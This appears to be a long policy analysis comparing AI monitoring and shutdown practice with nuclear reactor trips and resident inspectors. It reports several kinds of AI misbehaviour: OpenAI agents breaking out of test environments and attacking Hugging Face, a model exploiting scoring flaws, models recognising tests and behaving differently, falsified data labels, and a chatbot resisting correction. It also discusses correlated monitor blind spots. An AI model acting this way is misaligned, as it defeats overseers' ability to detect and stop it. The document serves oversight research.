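This arithmetic is a strong argument for mild automatic responses. If Fable's safeguards triggered in as many as 5 per cent of 10 million sessions, they would affect 500,000 sessions, nearly all presumably without harmful intent. Suspending that many customers would be unreasonable, but giving them a somewhat weaker model for one conversation is an annoyance that Anthropic judged acceptable. A company could therefore set a low threshold for switching models and a much higher one for suspending an account, or leave suspension to a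 human reviewer. Reactors also respond in stages, with a rod block that acts before the trip.

Voting could also help. Suppose the company runs three monitors with the same error rates and acts only when at least two of them flag a session. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or more wrongly flag a harmless session is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. That leaves about 30 false alarms a month instead of 10,000. Recall improves too, because two monitors can outvote one that misses. The benefit shrinks quickly if the monitors share errors:

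| Arrangement | False alarms a month | Harmful sessions caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,000 | 9.5 |
| Two of three, independent errors | 30 | 9.9 |
| Two of three, 5 per cent of each monitor's errors common to all three | 530 | 9.9 |
| Two of three, all errors shared | 10,000 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the company pays for three monitors and gains nothing.

### Whether monitors make the same mistakes

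There seems to be no published figure for how often different AI monitors fail on the same case. The indirect evidence suggests that it would be a mistake to assume they fail independently, at least if they are built in similar ways.

Fable's false alarms depended on what the questions were about. If its classifiers had blocked questions at random at their overall rate of 36 per cent, the probability of blocking all 15 high-school biology questions would have been about one in 5 million. The classifiers' rules were a common cause of error, much like the neglected latches at Salem. A second classifier trained on the same rules would very likely have blocked the same questions, so a vote between the two would have removed few of these false alarms. Rewriting the rules removed most of the biology switches at once.

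Missed cases may also cluster. In AISI's test, a single monitor's miss rate varied more than a hundredfold with the source of the test cases, so some types of attack were much harder to recognise than others. It is plausible that the same types are hard for other monitors, which would then tend to miss the same attacks, but AISI's result for one monitor cannot establish this.

Monitors are less likely to fail together if they read different things. If an agent cheats without mentioning it in its chain of thought, a monitor that reads only the reasoning has nothing to detect, but one that reads the agent's commands might still notice. Reactor designers also use this kind of diversity, but it works less well if both monitors are copies of one language model or were trained on the same examples. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots and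 other machines, similarly warns that redundant components may share software, calibration or power supplies.

Companies could measure the overlap by running their monitors on the same set of harmful cases and counting the cases that two of them both miss. If each monitor misses 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both should miss the same case about once in 400. If they miss the same 12 cases in 400, most of their misses are shared, and adding a third monitor of the same kind would probably not help much.

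## Incident records: how AI systems have been stopped in practice

An accurate monitor does little good if nobody stops the system it flags. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviewed about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and analysed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 per cent of those analysed, nothing stopped the system. The data end in May 2026, so the study omits two stops from that summer that have unusually detailed timelines.

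### How Perez coded the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near harms. It held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and applied the rules to the remaining 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. For each incident, they read the same summary and up to eight reports, without seeing each other's answers. They decided whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether something could have stopped it. The first question was used to remove 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

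The models' answers matched in 80 per cent of the remaining incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on what could have stopped it. Because most incidents involved no stop, answers would often match by chance. A score that corrects for this, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second.

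Perez settled some disagreements personally and others with rules fixed in advance. The rest were coded against Perez's argument, for instance by counting a disputed stop as a stop. Coding them the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 per cent. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

The definition of a stop is hard to apply consistently. It excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so Perez recorded no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service days after one hit a small child. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop. One could defend the distinction, but another researcher might well classify both cases the same way.

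### What stopped the systems, and what was missing

Something stopped the system in 241 incidents:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

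In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after it began producing racist messages. In 2019, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. Automatic cut-offs, the closest equivalent to a reactor trip, were the rarest kind of stop.

In the other 972 incidents, Perez judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 and possible but absent in 632. If a company could have switched off its system but had no duty to do so, a coder could reasonably choose either group, and the two models' classifications differed in 273 cases.

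Perez asked what was missing in the 632 incidents without a stop. In 506 of them, or 80 per cent, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it. In the other 126 incidents, the technology to stop the system did not yet exist.

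The 80 per cent figure depends on one coding rule. Perez treated the spread of AI-generated material such as deepfakes as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have it removed. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to 41 per cent. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends on how one classifies these harms.

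The missing element was legal in only 20 per cent of cases involving physical harm. It was legal in 14 per cent of cases involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, compared with 87 per cent for systems that were not agentic.

Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents, against 18 per cent for non-agentic ones. Perez does not claim to know why. The category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, many of which have an operator or regulator who can take them out of service. These results are weak evidence about software agents, such as those that write code. Of the 30 agentic incidents in which the technology for a stop was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The models' answers also differed more on how autonomous a system was than on what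 had stopped it.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### Why 80 per cent is not a failure rate

Perez's figure isn't comparable to a reactor's chance of failing to trip. American plants have to report every unplanned trip of a critical reactor, even if nothing went wrong afterward, while the AI database collects things that went wrong. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a dangerous request, there is usually no harm to report, so the block doesn't enter the database. Automatic stops could therefore be far more common than 32 in 1,213.

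Companies also stop work without announcing it. Perez notes that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two interruptions to its development work that it had not announced at the time. In February it had undone part of a model's training after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. Both interruptions affected development rather than public use, but they show how much a record built from public reports can miss.

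The study is better evidence about which institutions act once harm has become public. Even on that question, its mix of cases depends on what journalists and others choose to report.

### June 2026: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government caused Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users. The times below come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and a later Anthropic post.

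| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that it has found a way past the safeguards |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
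| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a formal directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon's report triggered the government's response. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

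If Anthropic's tests are right, this was close to a spurious trip, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. But the tests are the company's own, and the directive gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

The legal authority came from export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm says that applying such controls to AI models and access to them is unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

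The directive was poorly suited to the problem. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available, which gave most customers a weaker substitute. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for at least two weeks.

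The government published no conditions for restoring access. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked what the criteria were and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The first approval came eight days later and reportedly covered around 100 organisations (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) said it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

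By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and government researchers had tested it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three further commitments in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

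Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when a way past a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. It proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A score like this could eventually serve as a setpoint for withdrawing a model, but Anthropic did not say in its June proposal what score would justify withdrawal.

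### July 2026: the intrusion at Hugging Face

A month later, Hugging Face stopped an attack on itself by AI agents. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of agents, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The campaign lasted roughly four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company's system for sorting security alerts with language models flagged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week and attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents. By the time of publication, the company had shut the agents out but did not know whose they were.

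By Perez's account, OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI presentation, reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

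OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its technical report in August traced the agents' behaviour back to May, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore isn't an independent check on how OpenAI handled the earlier signs.

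Hugging Face needed no special legal authority, because any company may shut an intruder out of its own systems. It also didn't need to know who the intruder was. It could therefore act quickly once someone noticed the intrusion, but this protected only Hugging Face, because the agents were running at OpenAI, beyond its control.

Perez describes this as a general difficulty with agents. Someone can halt the model, cut its access to tools, shut down the servers that run the model or the agent's program, withhold computer chips or turn off the power. Different firms often control these measures, and using one may leave the activity going elsewhere. If the model stops producing text, for instance, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Halting the agent also doesn't undo the messages and payments it has already sent.

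No outside authority set conditions for OpenAI to resume its tests. The company announced new security measures, and in August it went further with Astra, a model in development that it thought might have reached OpenAI's own "Critical" level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls and confined the model to isolated test environments, while development continued. OpenAI decided both what triggered the pause and the conditions for resuming. Many of the proposals that followed that summer's events, including Amodei's call for embedded evaluators, were more about how fast companies should develop AI than about how to stop a system already running.

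### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to give the people overseeing them a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. Organisations using such a system must also suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk even when used as instructed.

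These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

No public authority may press the stop button. National regulators can order a recall, which can include disabling a system in use, but they may give the company up to 15 working days to comply before they step in. For general-purpose models like Fable 5, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the closest European equivalent to the American action in June.

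The United States has no comparable law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain kinds of incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill had one cosponsor and went to a subcommittee, and Congress had not passed it as of early October 2026.

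The bill would probably not have changed much in either of that summer's cases. It responds to incidents that have already happened, while the June directive followed a report of what someone might do. In July, officials would not have known which company to give an order to until OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and by then the attack was over.

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stops: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, one Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. The California law is a marginal case because it requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation. Under the older Korean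 law, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

The proportion is less meaningful than the list because the forty include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots that closely resemble one another. Counting those as one would make it seven out of 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving and aviation. Some of those laws give regulators strong powers to stop a system, and regulators have used them, as when California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021.

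None of the forty documents specifies who may let a stopped system resume or what evidence they would need. Since the failures at Salem, nuclear plants have had to analyse an unplanned shutdown before restarting, which settles part of that question in advance.

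## First trials of outside evaluators inside AI companies

OpenAI's agents showed signs of breaking out of their test environments for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. Outside testers had little chance of noticing, because they usually saw a model only when it was almost ready for release. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to give outsiders earlier and broader access. The agreements OpenAI has since signed give evaluators more access than they had before, but less than its chief executive promised.

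### What outside testers could see before

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the older arrangement. Outside organisations tested early versions of a model or reviewed the company's own methods, and specialists tried the model on work from their fields. Some testers could read the model's chain of thought. Testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI had to approve anything they wrote about the work before publication. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, the contract's terms are also confidential.

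Testers could also be short of time. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also remarked on being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* does not count the low rates as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

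A control rod falls at the same speed whether or not a technician is watching, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, much as the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom could wake when a visitor came in. Counting only the samples in which the model doesn't mention a test would not solve the problem, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Google's Gemini 4 Argon greeted its evaluators in its chain of thought, which suggests that it was writing partly for them.

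Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst harm could happen while a company uses a model internally, often long before public release. The danger also depends on company procedures that testing the model alone reveals little about, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when a monitor flags a problem. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose during development, so a test of the final version would have come too late.

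An evaluator inside the company could look at records of what models did during training and ordinary internal work, settings that looked less like tests. The evaluator could also ask an engineer why nobody had followed up a warning.

### The September promises

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), company leaders made embedded evaluators the first step, and companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that commitment on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in favour of embedding evaluators.

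Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter about what the promise ought to mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

- evaluators should be independent of the company, with full editorial control, no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on their findings
- each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public
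- evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak to the company's board without a filter
- companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions
- evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties

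The third condition allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Several signatories run organisations that do this kind of work, including Transluce, so they are partly setting out the terms they would like. But the first condition would cost them business, since an evaluator could not sell other significant services to a company it assesses.

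OpenAI also links its programme to the commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that the programme meets those commitments but says it falls short of Altman's pledge. If both judgements are right, the accord does not require employee-level access, and Altman's pledge, which he made in a social media post, is more demanding.

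### GovAI's seven questions, and one set of answers

The AI governance research group GovAI published the most systematic proposal three days after the open letter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, argues that the risks from a model depend on how its developer uses and governs it internally. Evaluators who work on the premises can study those practices in more depth and change direction as they learn. The company can also keep sensitive material more secure than if it sent that material out.

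The paper examines seven choices that anyone setting up such an assessment has to make. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published enough about its agreement with OpenAI to show how the arrangement handles each choice. The answers below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Design question | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Scope | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
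| Information gathering | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Duration | Six weeks |
| Timing | From early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Terms of engagement | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the individual evaluators |
| Disclosure | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
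| Escalation | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee |

GovAI recommends that companies start assessments now, covering at least three subjects: how they monitor agents used internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and how well their models are aligned. Assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns.

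Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fall far short of continuous oversight. The short stay matters less for events that leave a record, because Transluce can read many transcripts from before it arrived. But an evaluator who leaves in January cannot see whether OpenAI corrects a weakness in March, or what it does with a model that it starts training in April. Resident inspectors stay long enough to check on such later developments, although those at Davis-Besse did not always follow up.

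Quarterly reports would also be less likely than annual ones to describe models that the company has already replaced.

Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the disclosure terms bar it from publishing results about that model. The public will therefore learn about the released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent, but nothing specific about the internal one. Yet harm from models in internal use was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies.

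The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees the company's safety work, will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. At Davis-Besse, warnings reached one regional manager and went no further. Direct access to a board committee should make that less likely, provided the committee acts on what it reads.

### The other three evaluators at OpenAI

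OpenAI announced all four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo's pilot is the longest with a published length. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They are to assess whether models try to subvert the means by which people align and control them or their successors. The work consists of checking four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

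1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

There are no settled requirements to inspect AI companies against, but evaluators can partly make up for this by checking specific claims. A claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is definite enough for evidence to refute. The weakness of this approach is that the company has a large say in which claims to put forward, whereas a nuclear plant can't leave an inconvenient requirement out of its licence.

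Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. This is an improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms were confidential.

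Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

METR's assignment is to investigate misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. It can sample checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and read the records of OpenAI's monitors to look for failures the company missed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second project to assess the monitors. That project could supply some of the missing figures on recall, if METR can publish them.

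Goodfire is a doubtful example of an outside evaluator. It will publish some findings, but its analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make training safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Technical help can be useful without being independent, but if OpenAI is an important customer, Goodfire's findings deserve less weight as an outside check than those of Transluce, which takes no payment for its pilot.

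### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the *initial* access the company intended to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

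Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. The assessment has two stages, and OpenAI's announcement described the access for the first. If OpenAI meant to start with part of one training run and widen access later, Meinke's description could be accurate for now but misleading about the plan. But for that first stage, OpenAI had promised access to more than one selected model and checkpoint, along with training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims.

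As Meinke describes it, the memo is hard to fault. Part of one training run could provide evidence of what that part rewarded, and perhaps of whether monitors could follow the model's reasoning there. It could not show that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because internal use comes after the training and involves other models too. An evaluator who found nothing wrong in such a small sample could honestly report only that result.

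Before entering the pilot, Apollo had said that the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating as of early December, so the access may improve. Apollo's freedom to complain has already been of some use, because outsiders would otherwise still assume that it had the access OpenAI announced.

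### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic had also promised independent evaluators employee-level access, and its pledge prompted Altman's. Earlier in the year, David Rein had tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside for METR's study of four companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could go into the public report.

In November, METR published a more pointed assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR internal data to help it judge how much AI was speeding up AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

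The estimate covers tasks with a clear measure of success, and models may be improving at a different rate on work that is harder to score. The estimate still matters for oversight because faster progress gives evaluators less time to study each model before the next one arrives. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

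METR also disagreed with the company in public, saying in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind, because Anthropic may already have been preparing the statement.

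Readers cannot check the central estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is plausible, since a description of how one company doubled its pace would be valuable to its rivals. However, the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is a reason to give that judgement some weight, but a second evaluator with access to the same data would be a better check than METR's reputation.

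American nuclear utilities in the 1980s could share data on trips more freely than AI companies can share safety information. A more reliable feedwater pump at one plant did not take customers from another, whereas facts that bear on the safety of an AI system can also be trade secrets.

### "Employee-like" access

OpenAI's critics mostly accept that its programme is better than nothing, but they object that it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

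Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Slack could serve a similar purpose, since a remark such as "the monitor was off again last night" may never reach a formal document, and evaluators can't ask for records of an event they don't know about.

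OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, selecting those that mattered most for the claims being assessed. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees beyond those already approved.

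Some limits on evaluators' access are reasonable. The same few organisations assess several rival companies, and Apollo alone has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A careless evaluator could reveal one company's methods to another. Giving more people access to unreleased models also gives attackers more accounts to steal. Even the open letter's proposal would keep customers' sensitive data from evaluators.

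These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. Concern about theft is a good reason to make evaluators work on site and on the company's equipment, which they do. It is a weaker reason to keep them out of Slack, because an evaluator who is trustworthy enough to read a secret model's raw chain of thought could presumably be trusted with selected channels about monitoring. The Transluce agreement lets OpenAI redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. The open letter would allow redactions only to protect a short list of interests. OpenAI could adopt that list without giving up any protection for its trade secrets.

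The suspicion grew when three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared it was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI describes the November programme as a first phase that it intends to build on.

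Korbak knows from experience what outside investigators need, but is hardly a neutral witness to OpenAI's motives so soon after being dismissed. The dismissals alone do not show that OpenAI was punishing anyone for helping evaluators. Whatever the reason for them, they could still discourage the remaining staff from speaking freely, and an embedded evaluator depends on staff being willing to do so.

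### Embedded evaluators beside resident inspectors

| | NRC resident inspector | Embedded evaluator at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A government regulator | An outside research organisation or company |
| Legal powers | Access guaranteed by regulation, with enforcement by the NRC | Rights under an agreement with OpenAI |
| Tenure | Generally up to ten years at one plant (seven until September 2025) | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
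| Access | The same immediate access as regular employees | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Worker allegations | Workers can go directly to the inspector | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff it has not approved |
| Publication | Public reports every quarter | Public reports, after OpenAI has had the chance to request redactions |
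| Power to stop | None personally, but licence limits or an NRC order can force a shutdown | None in the announced terms |

American regulations already give resident inspectors something close to "employee-like access." A plant would break the law by refusing it, and residents don't have to negotiate it for each inspection. An AI company that invites evaluators in can also reduce their access, as Apollo says has happened.

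The difference in the amount of work is smaller than it might look from the table. If all six of Apollo's people work full time for four months, they will spend 24 person-months at OpenAI, as much as two residents spend at a plant in a year, and residents use some of that time for administration. But Apollo will be there for only those four months, so it won't have the chance to notice changes during the rest of the year or see whether a promised repair took place.

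Evaluators on a short stay have less time to grow close to the staff or to take odd practices for granted. But they may have another reason to be lenient, because Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027 and only OpenAI can grant it. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not this one. Factory auditors face a similar conflict when their firms need repeat business. Multi-year agreements with a guaranteed level of access would reduce the pressure. So would letting someone other than the company choose the evaluators, as the NRC chooses its residents.

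The rules on talking to staff may be the most serious weakness. Both times that people were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, an insider gave the warning. An OpenAI employee worried about a model can approach Apollo, but unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. NPR's account of this rule does not suggest that OpenAI would forbid the conversation, but an employee who fears the company's reaction will probably not start one.

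Asking OpenAI to confirm what employees say resembles the NRC's reliance on Peach Bottom's owner to check the 2007 complaint about sleeping guards. Apollo is somewhat better placed because it can look for independent evidence and tell the public if OpenAI declines to confirm a statement. If the NRC had announced that it was taking the owner's word, someone might have objected before a guard filmed colleagues sleeping.

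Neither a resident inspector nor an evaluator can personally shut anything down. But a resident who shows that a diesel generator doesn't work can trigger the time limit in the plant's licence, while an evaluator who finds that a monitor doesn't work can tell OpenAI, inform the board committee if the agreement provides for it, and publish whatever isn't redacted. Evaluators can also refuse to vouch for a model. Apollo declined in February 2026 to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic still released the model.

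## Arguments for and against carrying the two practices over to AI

No AI monitor or embedded evaluator yet does for AI what an automatic trip or a resident inspector does for a reactor. AI monitors and embedded evaluators may be too new, or AI may lack something the nuclear practices depend on, in which case more time and money would not be enough.

### What the nuclear analogy can teach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear precedents to make recommendations about AI. The works cover the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Trips and resident inspectors belong to the last area, where the research is relatively recent and researchers are fairly optimistic that regulators can adapt proven methods.

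Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that people can learn from the differences a comparison reveals. For instance, researchers who studied how to verify arms control agreements found that software would be much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Some of them concluded that governments should track advanced chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

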